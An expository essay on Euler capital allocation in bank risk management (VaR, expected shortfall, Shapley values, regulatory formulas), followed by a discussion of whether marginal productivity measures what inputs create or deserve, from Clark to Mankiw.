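Let $L_i$ be the loss on position $i$ over some fixed period, with gains counted as negative losses, and let $L = L_1 + \dots + L_n$ be the loss on the portfolio. Let $u_i$ be the size of position $i$ relative to its present size, so every $u_i$ is currently 1. The Euler share of position $i$ is the partial derivative of the capital with respect to $u_i$.

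Three common risk measures are the standard deviation, Value-at-Risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES). A bank that uses the standard deviation, $\sigma(L)$, usually multiplies it by a constant to get its capital. VaR at 99 per cent is the smallest amount that the loss has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding. It doesn't depend on how bad the worst 1 per cent of cases are. ES at 99 per cent does, because it is the average of VaR over all levels from 99 per cent up. If losses have a smooth distribution, ES equals the average loss when the loss is at least as large as the VaR.

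Dirk Tasche's *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* gives the Euler share for each measure, under some smoothness conditions.

| Risk measure | Capital | Euler share of position $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | $\sigma(L)$ | $\mathrm{Cov}(L_i, L)/\sigma(L)$ |
| Value-at-Risk | $\mathrm{VaR}(L)$ | $\mathbb{E}[L_i \mid L = \mathrm{VaR}(L)]$ |
| Expected shortfall | $\mathbb{E}[L \mid L \ge \mathrm{VaR}(L)]$ | $\mathbb{E}[L_i \mid L \ge \mathrm{VaR}(L)]$ |

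The first share contains the covariance between the position and the portfolio, which is positive if they tend to lose money at the same time. The covariance appears because differentiating the variance, $\sigma^2$, with respect to $u_i$ gives $2\sigma\,\partial\sigma/\partial u_i = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(L_i, L)$.

A position's VaR share is its average loss in the cases where the portfolio loses exactly the VaR, and its ES share is its average loss in those cases and all worse ones. The shares add up to the portfolio's total because the positions' losses add up to the portfolio's loss in every case. When a position grows, some cases enter the worst 1 per cent and others leave it. This has no first-order effect on ES, because the portfolio's loss in all of these cases is close to the VaR and equal amounts of probability enter and leave.

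If the losses are jointly normal with an average of zero, the standard deviation, VaR and ES all divide the capital in the same percentages. The 99 per cent VaR is then 2.33 times the standard deviation and the 99 per cent ES is 2.67 times the standard deviation, so switching measures multiplies every position's capital by the same factor. The choice of measure affects the percentages when the positions differ in how lopsided or extreme their losses are.

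### Hedges and negative shares

Take two positions with standard deviations of 3 and 4 again, but let their correlation be −0.8 instead of zero, so that the first usually gains when the second loses. Their covariance is $-0.8 \times 3 \times 4 = -9.6$, and the standard deviation of the portfolio is

$$\sqrt{9 + 16 - 2 \times 9.6} = \sqrt{5.8} \approx 2.41.$$

The first position's covariance with the portfolio is $9 - 9.6 = -0.6$ and the second's is $16 - 9.6 = 6.4$. Dividing these by 2.41 gives Euler shares of −0.25 and 2.66.

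A negative share means that a slight increase in the position would reduce the total risk. The hedge's share is small compared with the reduction in risk it provides, since the bank would have a risk of 4 without it. Most of this reduction goes to the second position, whose share is 2.66 instead of 4. The hedge's own share is small because the hedge is already close to the size that minimizes the total risk. At half its present size, its share would be −0.87. If it were about 7 per cent larger than it is now, the total risk would be at its minimum and the share would be zero. Beyond that size, the share would be positive.

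The bank's risk would rise to 4 without the first position and to 3 without the second, so their removal contributions are negative, at −1.59 and −0.59. Tasche proves that for smooth, subadditive risk measures of degree one, a removal contribution is never larger than the Euler share, so removal contributions can't sum to more than the total. He mentions a workaround that scales them to sum to the total. In this portfolio, it would multiply both by a negative number, assigning 1.76 to the hedge and 0.65 to the position it protects. The Shapley value assigns them 0.70 and 1.70, respectively.

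Comparing a position's Euler share with its stand-alone risk also helps locate concentrations. When the two positions are uncorrelated, the portfolio's risk is 5, which is 71 per cent of the stand-alone total of 7. The first position's share of 1.8 is 60 per cent of its stand-alone risk, and the second's share of 3.2 is 80 per cent. Because the first percentage is below the portfolio's 71 per cent and the second is above it, adding a little to the first position would make the portfolio more diversified, while adding a little to the second would make it less so.

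### Which positions should a bank expand?

The axioms of Denault and Kalkbrener support Euler shares as a fair or consistent division. Tasche's own argument is about the decisions that the shares lead to. Many banks judge a business by its return on risk-adjusted capital, which is its expected profit divided by its capital. Let $m_i$ be the expected profit of position $i$, $\rho$ the bank's capital, $\rho_i$ the derivative of the capital with respect to $u_i$, and $R$ the total expected profit divided by $\rho$. By the quotient rule,

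$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial u_i} = \frac{m_i - R\rho_i}{\rho}.$$

Expanding the position slightly therefore raises the bank's return exactly when $m_i > R\rho_i$. If $\rho_i$ is positive, this means the position earns a higher return on its Euler share than the bank earns on its capital.

Tasche proved that the derivatives $\rho_i$ are the only shares that give the right signal for all expected profits. Suppose the bank uses a share $a_i$ smaller than $\rho_i$. If the expected profit lies between $R a_i$ and $R\rho_i$, the position appears to beat the bank's return, but expanding it would lower that return. A share that is too large leads to the opposite mistake.

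Suppose the two positions in the uncorrelated portfolio have expected profits of 0.38 and 0.62, so the bank earns 1 on capital of 5, a return of 20 per cent. If the bank divides the capital by Shapley values, the positions are assigned 2 and 3 and earn 19.0 and 20.7 per cent, so the bank would expand the second. If it uses Euler shares, they are assigned 1.8 and 3.2 and earn 21.1 and 19.4 per cent, so it would expand the first. Making the first position 10 per cent larger raises the bank's return to 20.02 per cent, while making the second 10 per cent larger lowers it to 19.94 per cent.

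These effects are small, and the guarantee holds only for small changes. Doubling the first position would lower the return to 19.1 per cent. The return is highest when the first position is about 9 per cent larger than it is now, and at that size both positions earn the same return on their Euler shares. Tasche gives an example with two loan portfolios in which the returns become equal, and the overall return peaks, when the first makes up about 70 per cent of the total.

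A ratio of profit to capital is no use for a hedge with a negative share. If the hedge with a share of −0.25 has an expected profit of 0.1, its return is −40 per cent, although expanding it would add profit and reduce risk. Comparing $m_i$ with $R\rho_i$ still works. If $R$ is 20 per cent, $R\rho_i$ is −0.05, so the hedge is worth expanding as long as its expected loss is less than 0.05.

This argument does not require the shares to add up to the total risk. By Euler's theorem, they add up for every portfolio only if the risk measure has degree one. Tasche concludes that a smooth risk measure can have shares with both properties only in that case.

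He also lists two objections from other authors. One, from Schwaiger (2006), is that the Euler rule doesn't suit institutions with separate risk units. This is a fair criticism of how a bank might use the shares. A desk can't calculate its own share without data on the whole portfolio, and each desk's figure assumes that the other desks' positions don't change. If several desks expand at once, the bank's return may fall even though each desk passed the test.

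Gründl and Schmeiser (2007) found that insurers don't need to allocate capital at all. Tasche's theorem partly supports them, because an insurer deciding whether to expand one line of business needs only the derivative for that line. It has to divide all its capital among the lines only for other purposes, such as charging every line for the cost of capital.

### Estimating the shares

The formulas assume the bank knows the distribution of its losses. In practice it estimates the distribution from past or simulated scenarios, and VaR shares are much harder to estimate this way than the total VaR. Suppose a bank with two desks has 100 equally likely scenarios, and these are the seven worst.

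| Scenario | Loss at desk A | Loss at desk B | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 22 | 4 | 26 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| 4 | 19 | 4 | 23 |
| 5 | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| 6 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| 7 | 3 | 16 | 19 |

The 95 per cent VaR is 20, because the loss exceeds 20 in five scenarios out of 100. Only the sixth scenario determines this number, so the Euler shares are the desks' losses in that scenario, 18 and 2. If better data reduce desk A's loss there from 18 to 16.5, the scenario's total loss falls to 18.5, and the seventh scenario determines the VaR instead. The VaR falls only from 20 to 19, but the shares change from 18 and 2 to 3 and 16.

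Expected shortfall at 95 per cent is the average of the five worst losses, which is 25, and the desks' shares are 12.4 and 12.6. The correction to the sixth scenario doesn't affect them. If another scenario replaced one of the worst five, each desk's share would change by only a fifth of the difference between its losses in the two scenarios.

Running more simulations does not make direct estimates of the Euler shares of VaR reliable. Scaringi and Bianchetti simulated ten independent positions with identical normal distributions, so each should receive a tenth of the total. Even with a million samples, the direct estimates for VaR did not converge, while those for ES and the standard deviation did. The correct VaR share is 0.74. A larger sample locates the VaR more precisely, but the estimated share is still one position's loss in a single scenario. That loss has a standard deviation of 0.95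 around the correct value, regardless of the number of samples. With 10,000 samples, the ES share at the same level is an average over 100 scenarios, which reduces its standard deviation to about 0.1.

Boonen (2019), in *Static and Dynamic Risk Capital Allocations With the Euler Rule*, used a simulated history to study this volatility in static problems and in dynamic ones, which involve a sequence of allocations over time. He found that Euler shares of VaR were very sensitive to measurement error, and that a small change in the problem could make them jump. Euler shares of ES were less volatile, but still more volatile than shares proportional to each position's stand-alone risk. The proportional rule's stability isn't a reason to prefer it, because the rule is stable only by ignoring how the positions interact, and it would treat a hedge as a source of risk.

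Boonen recommends fitting a known type of distribution to the data, then calculating the shares from it. This uses all the data instead of one scenario, but it makes the shares depend on the type of distribution chosen. If the bank fits a normal distribution, for instance, the shares will reflect only covariances, even if one desk's worst losses are far more extreme than its everyday ones.

Tasche suggests a method that assumes less: averaging a position's losses over all scenarios, with most weight on those where the portfolio's loss is close to the VaR. In Scaringi and Bianchetti's test, this estimate converged to nearly the right value, though more slowly than approximations that use covariances. The method's shares don't quite add up to the VaR, but Tasche reports that the difference is usually small. The shares from the covariance approximation do add up exactly, but they lose the guarantee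 about returns.

VaR shares can also be hard to accept when the distribution is known exactly. *Some Properties of Euler Capital Allocation* (Holden, 2024) gives an example with two independent positions. The first loses 200 with a probability of 0.75 per cent and otherwise loses nothing, and the second loses 100 with the same probability. The portfolio's 99 per cent VaR is 100, and the portfolio loses exactly 100 only when the second position fails alone. The second position therefore receives all of the capital, although the first is clearly riskier.

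These shares are correct as derivatives, since the VaR would fall if the second position shrank slightly and would stay the same if the first did. But they reward the second manager for taking more risk. If he raised his possible loss from 100 to 201, the bank's VaR would double to 200 and the first position would receive all of it. ES for the original portfolio is 175.6, of which the first position receives 150 and the second 25.6.

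A bank whose regulator requires VaR might therefore keep VaR for the total and divide it in proportion to the ES shares. Holden argues against this with a second example, in which a bank mixes two assets with heavy-tailed losses. The mix with the highest return on capital has 30 per cent in the first asset if VaR sets the capital and 70 per cent if ES does. If VaR sets the capital and ES divides it, the two assets show very different returns at the best mix, and a bank that adjusts the mix until their returns are about equal ends up far from the best one. This follows from Tasche's theorem, because the ES shares are not the derivatives of VaR. A bank with a VaR requirement has to choose between VaR shares, which correctly indicate how to adjust the mix but are hard to estimate, and ES shares, which are easier to estimate but may indicate the wrong adjustment.

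### Capital rules that don't scale in proportion

All three risk measures have degree one. Sometimes a bank would like to use a measure of another degree, and then taking a root is enough. Calderín-Ojeda, Chen and Tan (2026), in *Capital allocation and tail central moments for the multivariate normal mean-variance mixture*, start from the complaint that ES, as an average, doesn't show how widely the worst losses are spread. They propose measuring the spread with

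$$M_k = \mathbb{E}\left[(L - \mathrm{ES})^k \mid L > \mathrm{VaR}\right],$$

which for $k = 2$ is the variance of the losses beyond the VaR. Doubling the portfolio multiplies $M_k$ by $2^k$, so the Euler shares would sum to $k$ times the total. They define the share of position $i$ as the covariance between $L_i$ and $(L - \mathrm{ES})^{k-1}$ among losses beyond the VaR. These shares add up to $M_k$. Each is the derivative divided by $k$, so they are also the Aumann–Shapley shares. Some may be negative, which Calderín-Ojeda and colleagues interpret as a diversification benefit.

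They also point out that the $k$-th root of $M_k$ has degree one, so the Euler rule applies to it. The shares are then the same covariances divided by $M_k^{1 - 1/k}$. Both versions divide the total in the same percentages, but only the root keeps Tasche's guarantee. For example, the ordinary variance of the uncorrelated portfolio is 25, and halving its derivatives gives shares of 9 and 16, in the same ratio as 1.8 and 3.2. With profits of 0.38 and 0.62, the first position earns 4.2 per cent on its share, while the portfolio earns 4 per cent on 25. But expanding the first position by 10 per cent lowers the portfolio's return to 3.9 per cent, because the variance grows faster than the profit.

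Taking a root doesn't help if a formula adds parts with different degrees, and many regulations use such formulas. Sui and Tang (2026), in *RiskTrace*, wrote eleven capital, margin and valuation frameworks as mathematical models and tested three ways of dividing the total in each. Path averaging is the Aumann–Shapley rule, with the path starting at an empty portfolio. "Restricted" means the method works only on a specified range of portfolios.

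| Framework | Main obstacle | Euler | Path averaging | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel internal models for market risk | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| VaR and ES from a list of scenarios | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classic SPAN margin at the CME clearing house | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Basel capital for credit valuation adjustments | Square roots that can reach zero | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
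| Basel standardised approach for market risk | Jumps | No | No | Restricted |
| SIMM margin for derivatives | Concentration multipliers | No | Restricted | Restricted |
| Basel output floor | Fixed amounts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Basel exposure to derivatives counterparties | Fixed collateral | No | Restricted | Yes |
| Valuation adjustments with collateral thresholds | Fixed thresholds | No | Yes | Yes |
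| Solvency II formula for insurers | Fixed pools that absorb losses | No | Restricted | Yes |
| Interest-rate risk on bank loans and deposits | Fixed caps | No | Yes | Yes |

Euler shares add up to the total in three frameworks, do so only over a restricted range in one, and fail to do so in seven. Path averaging fails in one framework, and the Shapley value fails in none. Kinks alone don't cause failures, because every supporting slope of a homogeneous function of degree one gives shares that add up to the total.

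The Basel output floor shows how a fixed amount causes a failure. It prevents a bank that uses its own models from reducing its requirement below 72.5 per cent of what standard formulas would give. The calculation includes amounts for credit and operational risk that don't change with the trades under consideration. Sui and Tang's small version has two trades of sizes $w_1$ and $w_2$ and capital of

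$$K = \max\{2 + w_1 + w_2,\; 1 + 3w_1 + 2w_2\}.$$

With one unit of each trade, the second expression is larger and the capital is 6. The derivatives are 3 and 2, so the Euler shares sum to 5. The missing unit is the fixed 1 in the second expression, which isn't due to either trade.

Path averaging gives shares of 2.33 and 1.67, and the Shapley value gives 2.5 and 1.5. Both pairs sum to 4 rather than 6, because an empty portfolio already needs capital of 2 and these methods divide only the increase. Sui and Tang count this as success because the remaining 2 is known and has a clear meaning, but a bank that wants to charge out all 6 units needs an additional rule whichever method it chooses. The Euler shares still correctly predict the effect of small changes. Increasing the first trade by 1% raises the capital by 0.03, while its path-averaged share would imply 0.023.

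Concentration multipliers make the Euler shares sum to more than the total. The Standard Initial Margin Model (SIMM) sets the collateral that two parties exchange for derivatives that they don't trade through a clearing house. Once a position $s$ is larger than a threshold $T$, the formula multiplies its margin by $\sqrt{s/T}$, so that part of the margin has degree 3/2. In Sui and Tang's example, the margin is $2s^{3/2} + a$, where $a$ is the size of a second item, whose charge has degree 1. At $s = 4$ and $a = 1$, the total is 17, but the Euler shares are 24 and 1, which sum to 25. Dividing both shares by 3/2 corrects the first to 16 but reduces the second to 0.67, so they sum to 16.67. Path averaging in effect divides each share by the degree of its own part, which gives 16 and 1.

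The standardised approach for market risk causes the most trouble because its capital formula contains jumps. At one step, the bank compares an upward and a downward movement in prices and uses the worse one, with a separate test to break ties. In one of Sui and Tang's examples, an arbitrarily small change in a position at such a tie raises the capital from 1.80 to 1.94. The capital has no slope at a jump, so the Euler shares are undefined there. Path averaging fails too, because the same tie occurs at every smaller scale of the portfolio. The Shapley value uses only the capital for each group of trades, so it still works if the formula gives a number for every group. The jumps are a problem only for portfolios that lie exactly on one, whereas in the other six frameworks the Euler shares fail over whole ranges of ordinary portfolios.

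Even a "yes" in the table can be of limited use to a bank. The internal-models rule compares today's risk with 1.5 times an average over recent months. In a simplified version with two dates, a position of 3 in the past and 1 today gives capital of $1.5 \times (3 + 1)/2 = 3$. Euler's rule divides this into 2.25 for the past position and 0.75 for today's. But the bank can't change its past position, so selling everything today would still leave capital of 2.25.

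Sui and Tang stress that their verdicts apply to the formalised models. Each model leaves out or infers some part of the official rule, such as a table of correlations, so the results don't validate the calculation that any particular bank or supervisor runs.

Insurers face a similar difficulty with reinsurance. Suppose a reinsurer pays the part of any loss above 10. A loss of 15 then costs the insurer 10, and so does a loss of 30, so doubling the insurer's business may not double its risk. Pesenti, Tsanakas and Millossovich (2018), in *Euler allocations in the presence of non-linear reinsurance*, show that Euler shares still add up if the contract's limits grow with the business, for example if the threshold is a multiple of the expected loss. They think it reasonable that insurers implicitly set limits this way, although contracts don't generally define them that way.

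In one example, a portfolio covers losses above a threshold on two lines of business, up to an overall cap. The first line has smaller but more skewed losses. Its Euler share is 37 per cent when the threshold equals the expected loss, and rises to 54 per cent when the threshold is 1.8 times the expected loss, so that only unusually large losses count.

### Euler and Shapley shares of a trading book

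Scaringi and Bianchetti compared the rules on a realistic trading book with hundreds of thousands of financial instruments. The book had four desks at the top level, twelve at the next and a larger number below that. They used the Basel 2.5 capital formula, which regulators introduced after the 2008 crisis, but left out its charge for defaults. The formula adds the VaR from the last 250 days to a stressed VaR from the worst 250-day period on record for the portfolio.

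At the top level, the desk with the largest stand-alone risk tended to offset the other two important desks in the stressed period, so the Shapley value gave it much less than the proportional rule did. The two estimates of the Euler shares differed considerably from the other rules' results, and Scaringi and Bianchetti concluded that these estimates were not close to the theoretical Euler shares. The comparison is therefore a stronger argument against estimating VaR shares from 250 days of data than against the Euler rule itself. The Basel rules due to replace this formula use ES in their internal models, and estimates of ES shares are more reliable.

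They recommend the Shapley value as the best compromise between simplicity, mathematical properties and the effort required. Its main drawback is computing time, because an exact calculation requires the capital of every possible group, and 20 units form more than a million groups. Averaging over a random sample of the orders in which units can be added avoids calculating them all. In a test with 20 units, 5,000 pairs of orders gave good estimates, and the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of units.

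Another reason for their preference is that Euler shares are negative more often. One test used five positions with equal stand-alone risk. Four had correlations of 0.3 with each other and −0.3 with the fifth. The total VaR was 5.78, so the proportional rule gave each position 1.16. The Shapley value gave the fifth position about 0.31, while its exact Euler share was −0.19.

Whether the negative number is a fault depends on its use. It correctly shows that the VaR would fall if the bank held slightly more of the position, which the Shapley value does not show. But a manager may find it odd to receive a credit for taking the position.

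Shapley values can also be negative, and Scaringi and Bianchetti propose two ways to remove negative shares. One replaces them with zero and the other with their absolute values. Both then scale all the shares down to add up to the total. Absolute values are hard to justify, because the more a position reduces the bank's risk, the larger its charge would be.

The Shapley value also causes difficulties in a bank with several levels of management. Splitting a division into desks changes the allocation, so the desks' shares generally don't add up to the share the division would receive as a single unit. Scaringi and Bianchetti suggest rescaling the desks' shares to match the division's or defining the division's share as the sum of its desks' shares. Euler shares don't need this adjustment, because the derivative for a division is the sum of the derivatives for its desks.

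## Is a marginal share what a component produced or deserves?

A bank can use Euler shares to decide which desk to expand without believing that each desk created its share of the risk. The American economist John Bates Clark held a similar belief about output, claiming in *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899) that free competition tends to give every agent of production "the amount of wealth which that agent creates". The reformer Henry George had argued that wages depend on what a man could produce on rent-free land, which led Clark to look for a way to separate labour's product from the product of everything labour works with.

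He thought a great deal depended on the answer. Socialists said that employers regularly rob workers of part of what they produce, and Clark wrote that if this were true, every right-minded man should become a socialist. His case against them amounts to this argument:

- The marginal product of a unit of labour or capital measures what that unit creates.
- Competition pays every unit its marginal product.
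- These payments use up the output, so nobody receives what somebody else created.
- People deserve what they create.
- The competitive division is therefore just.

Clark was more cautious about desert than about the rest. He wrote that whether a rule that gives each man his product is just in the highest sense was a matter of "pure ethics", outside his inquiry. But he also called a system that makes workers leave part of their product with the employer "an institutional robbery", which is a moral judgment. Fiorito and Vatiero observe in *On John Bates Clark's "Naive Productivity Ethics"* that he never says outright that productivity is an adequate standard of justice, though many passages imply it.

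### Joint output

J. A. Hobson and Walter Adriance attacked the claim that a unit creates its marginal product. Adriance (1914), in *Specific Productivity*, argued that nobody can isolate the product of one input. Pullen (2001), in *A Linguistic Analysis of the Marginal Productivity Theory of Distribution*, surveys the dispute and reports that Adriance asked, as one example, what fraction of the work a man does when he cuts down a tree and what fraction the axe does. Hobson and Adriance also thought the claim counts some of the output twice, because it credits the last worker with a product that comes from the whole workforce and its equipment, then does the same for every other worker and machine.

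*Elasticity of Supply as a Determinant of Distribution*, an essay in a volume honouring Clark, answers the charge of double counting with Euler's theorem. Crediting each input with all the output that would be lost without it would give a total of nearly four times the national product. But if every unit of an input is credited with what the last small unit adds, the shares sum exactly to the product, provided that output scales in proportion to the inputs. In the workshop with output $L^{2/3}K^{1/3}$, 27 units of labour and 8 of capital, removing either input would lose all 18 units of output, so the first method credits 18 to each, while the Euler shares are 12 for labour and 6 for capital.

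The shares therefore count nothing twice, but it doesn't follow that labour made 12 units and capital made 6. Compare a second workshop, with output

$$\tfrac49 L + \tfrac34 K.$$

In a second workshop, people knit by hand in one room and automatic looms run unattended in another. With 27 units of labour and 8 of capital, it makes 18 units, with marginal products of 4/9 and 3/4 and Euler shares of 12 and 6, all the same as in the original workshop. Here labour literally made 12 and capital made 6, since each would make the same amount without the other. In the original workshop, neither makes anything alone. The Euler shares are the same in both cases, so they can't be evidence of how much each one made.

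Clark's son, the economist John Maurice Clark, defended the idea of separate products in 1914. As Fiorito and Vatiero recount, he argued that if output falls when one input leaves, the loss is surely due to that input's absence and not to the inputs that remain. His argument explains the loss correctly, but it doesn't show how to divide the output. Removing all the capital from the original workshop would reduce output by 18, and so would removing all the labour.

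Pullen also argues that the inputs economists hold constant when they measure a marginal product still contribute to it. A fixed quantity of capital goes on working, just as a ladder goes on supporting the person who climbs it. He therefore prefers to call the increase in output when labour is added the "marginal product after labour", because "marginal product of labour" suggests that labour alone made it and so owns it.

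Pullen goes too far when he concludes that a firm that pays labour its full marginal product will have nothing left for capital and go bankrupt. If the workshop pays each of its 27 units of labour 4/9, it spends 12 and has 6 left for capital, just as rent remained for the landlord on Wicksteed's farm.

In another of Pullen's examples, an employer pays $10 for every 20 metres that a log rolls. One man can't move it, but two men roll it 20 metres. Pullen says that the theory would give all $10 to the second man. But the log wouldn't move if either man were missing, so each has the same claim to $10, and the claims sum to $20. This is the familiar problem that the contributions of whole people needn't add up to the total, and it doesn't depend on who arrived first.

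### Wages that fall while the work stays the same

Suppose the workshop's labour grows from 27 to 64 units while its capital stays at 8. Output rises from 18 to 32. The marginal product of labour falls from 0.44 to 0.33 and that of capital rises from 0.75 to 1.33, although no worker has become less skilled or diligent and the machines are the same. The shares, now 21.33 for labour and 10.67 for capital, still add up to the output.

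Clark could reply that each worker really creates less now, because each has less capital to work with. This is consistent, but it means that what a worker creates depends on how many others are working. That makes it harder to see why the worker should deserve less for the same effort and skill.

Hobson (1904), in *Marginal Units in the Theory of Distribution*, allowed that the case is simpler when a business can hire unlimited labour while its other inputs are fixed. The last worker then gets hardly any help from those inputs, and the wage is almost everything that this worker's arrival adds. But a million units of labour in the workshop would reduce the wage to about 0.013, so the case is little help in finding out what ordinary workers produce.

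Constant returns to scale make output proportional to all the inputs together, so they guarantee equal marginal and average products only for an input that works alone. HET Website is therefore mistaken when it suggests that, under constant returns, workers receive what they contribute because the two products are equal. The workshop has constant returns, yet output per unit of labour is 0.67 and the wage is 0.44. Over all 27 units of labour, the difference is the 6 units of output that go to capital.

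### Does labour use capital, or capital labour?

In Ellerman's alternative description of a marginal product, a firm that takes on more labour also uses more of its other inputs. If the workshop expanded at the lowest cost and input prices stayed the same, it would add 8/27 of a unit of capital for each unit of labour, and output would rise by 2/3. At 3/4 per unit, the extra capital costs 2/9, so labour's net addition is

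$$\tfrac23 - \tfrac29 = \tfrac49,$$

its ordinary marginal product. One can also start from capital. An extra unit of capital comes with 27/8 units of labour, which cost 3/2, and raises output by 9/4, so its net addition is 3/4. The calculation works equally well whether labour uses capital to make goods or capital uses labour.

Ellerman thinks the choice between these descriptions has to come from law and ethics, where only people can be responsible. A burglar's tools help to cause the burglary, but a court holds the burglar responsible for all of it. He quotes Friedrich von Wieser, who called land and capital "dead tools in the hand of man" when the question was a moral one, even though he helped to found the theory of marginal productivity. Ellerman also points out that employees don't legally own any share of the product. The employer owns all of it, owes the cost of all the inputs, and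 must pay wages even if an accident leaves nothing to sell.

Ellerman concludes that the people who work in a firm should jointly own everything it makes and owe the cost of what they use up. Under perfect competition, this would change who controls the firm and bears its risks, but not how much anyone receives. The workshop's workers would own 18 units and owe 6 for the capital, leaving them 12, the same as their wages. His argument therefore challenges Clark's account of ownership much more strongly than it challenges the amounts people receive.

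### In what units does capital come?

Another difficulty is how to measure the workshop's "8 units of capital". In 1953 the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson complained that students learn to measure labour in hours, but move on before they think to ask what the units of capital are. A real workshop has looms, carts and a building. Economists usually combine these into one quantity by adding up their values, which depend on the rate of profit.

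Harcourt, Cohen and Mata (2022), in *Search for a Will-O'-The-Wisp*, explain how Robinson valued machines by the labour needed to make them. If a machine takes $\ell$ units of labour, performed $t$ periods before it is ready, and the rate of profit per period is $r$, its value in units of labour is

$$\ell\,(1 + r)^t.$$

In an example with figures from the economist David Champernowne, one machine takes 20 units of labour and is ready at once. Another takes about 40.2 units, performed four periods in advance.

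| Rate of profit | Quick machine | Slow machine | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 40.2 | 60.2 |
| 5% | 20 | 48.9 | 68.9 |
| 10% | 20 | 58.9 | 78.9 |

The same two machines count as 31 per cent more capital when the rate of profit is 10 per cent than when it is zero. This is a serious problem for explaining the rate of profit by the marginal product of capital, because nobody can calculate the quantity of capital without already knowing that rate.

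The simplest reply is to treat each kind of machine as a separate input instead of adding them all together. Robert Solow, a leading economist on the other side of the dispute, pointed out that two plants of the same kind can produce the same amount, whatever the rate of profit. Euler's theorem allows any number of inputs, so each kind of machine can have its own units, marginal product and share, and the shares still add up to the total. Harcourt and colleagues accept that giving up a single measure of capital doesn't necessarily mean giving up the theory of marginal productivity, but they don't think this makes the theory safe.

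The reply saves the Euler shares but not Clark's explanation of interest. Clark distinguished machines, which wear out, from "permanent capital", a lasting fund of wealth, and held that the product of the fund's last unit sets the rate of interest. The marginal product of a particular loom determines only what a competitive firm would pay to use it. Turning that payment into a rate of return requires dividing it by the loom's value, which again depends on the rate of profit.

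### Is the owner entitled to what the input produces?

Even if capital really did create 6 of the workshop's 18 units, some person receives them, because a machine can't own anything. Clark distinguished functional distribution, which determines the pay of each kind of input, from personal distribution, which determines each person's income. But he thought that the first settled whether the second was just, because if every function receives what it produces, so does everyone who performs it.

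Thomas Nixon Carver, who had studied under Clark, rejected this step in a 1901 review of the book. As Fiorito and Vatiero report, he pointed out that a follower of Henry George could agree that land creates part of the output but deny that the landlord does. A socialist could say the same about machines and their owners. Carver did see some difference, since capital would not exist without capitalists, whereas land would exist without landlords. Fiorito and Vatiero find the distinction between an input and its owner in almost every later assessment of Clark's ethics, even those by his admirers.

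The marginal product of capital would be 0.75 whether the workshop's 6 units went to the woman who built the looms, her grandson, the state or the workers. According to the HET Website, Soviet planners after Stalin used marginal productivity to price inputs, so the principle is compatible with public ownership of capital. A defender of private ownership can appeal to saving, inheritance or the benefits of secure property, but each needs its own argument.

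### Ability, demand and desert

Even for labour, which seems an easier case because workers own it, John Maurice Clark conceded in 1914 that income would measure desert only under ideal competition and a perfectly just distribution of property, education and opportunity. Frank Knight thought even this claim was too strong, and asked whether inherited ability gives anyone a better moral claim than inherited property does.

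Knight also objected that the money value of a marginal product depends on demand and scarcity. A trivial performance can earn a fortune if it is rare enough, and an artist who shines shoes may receive exactly what he adds to the output of shined shoes. Herbert Davenport, another early critic, noted that an employer will pay for dishonest advertisements or false affidavits if they bring in enough money. Better competition wouldn't answer these objections, since they apply even when every worker is paid the value of his marginal product.

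The younger Clark eventually settled for the narrower principle that if two people have equal abilities and one does twice as much useful work, that person has a claim to twice the reward. Most people would probably agree, and payment by marginal product satisfies the principle, because someone who works twice as many hours in the workshop earns twice as much. But any other uniform hourly wage would satisfy it too. If labour received 9 units instead of 12, each hour would earn 1/3 of a unit, and twice the hours would still earn twice the pay. The principle only compares one worker with another, so it doesn't determine how much should go to capital.

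Mankiw (2010), in *Spreading the Wealth Around*, gives a modern defence of the view that marginal shares are deserved. He thinks the utilitarian case for redistribution would also require Americans to send much of their income to poorer countries and tall people to pay more tax, since they tend to earn more. Few voters would accept either. He proposes instead what he calls the Just Deserts Theory, which holds that people who contribute more to society deserve higher incomes. He observes that the public seldom resents the fortunes of J. K. Rowling or Steve Jobs but does resent an executive who fills the board with cronies. Since competitive markets pay inputs the value of their marginal products, Mankiw suggests that under ideal conditions everyone might receive their just deserts.

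The examples suggest that people care about contribution, but they don't show that people measure it by marginal product. The opening of Mankiw's later essay *Defending the One Percent* (2013) illustrates the difficulty. He imagines a society where supply and demand happen to give everyone the same income and everyone earns their marginal product. If tastes then changed, some people's marginal products would rise and others' would fall, although nobody had started working harder or better.

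Mankiw's 2010 paper also gives an argument that avoids the problem of joint production, because it doesn't require anyone to decide who created what. If any group is free to leave society and live on its own, only divisions in the core can last, and in large economies the core shrinks to the competitive outcomes. In a workshop with many small participants, the remaining division is 12 and 6. But the argument assumes that workers who leave can't take the machines with them. If they could take them, they would be able to make all 18 units without the owners. Freedom to leave therefore supports the competitive division only if the existing ownership is already legitimate, which is the point Carver had made against Clark.

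Mankiw thinks taxes on the rich can be just. Polluters get more than they contribute, so he would tax pollution. People with high incomes probably benefit more from public goods, which he thinks could justify even a progressive tax. He counts poverty relief as a public good too, because many people want it but would prefer somebody else to pay. He also accepts that data alone can't decide between his theory and utilitarianism.

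Some of his critics dispute the facts about pay. OFCE, a French economic research centre, replies that the top 1 per cent don't work under perfect competition, so their incomes don't match their marginal contribution to society. *Just Deserts?*, an essay on earnings in the United States, questions the theory of marginal productivity itself and emphasises differences in bargaining power. A defender of just deserts could accept the first criticism and call for stronger competition. The second is harder to accept, because if bargaining determines pay, income is poor evidence of contribution.

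### A theory of how much to hire

Economists can also use the mathematics without the ethical claims. In a 1955 reply to a critic, Fritz Machlup asked readers to forget what Clark had written about marginal productivity, and added that modern versions of the theory aren't meant to explain input prices. As the HET Website explains, a firm uses marginal products to decide how much of an input to hire at each price, which gives the demand for the input. The price also depends on supply.

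This modest version avoids the objections about desert, but Pullen finds that textbooks still describe a marginal product as an input's "contribution" and as what it "could produce". He thinks such words imply Clark's moral claim, even in books whose authors may have meant to leave it out.

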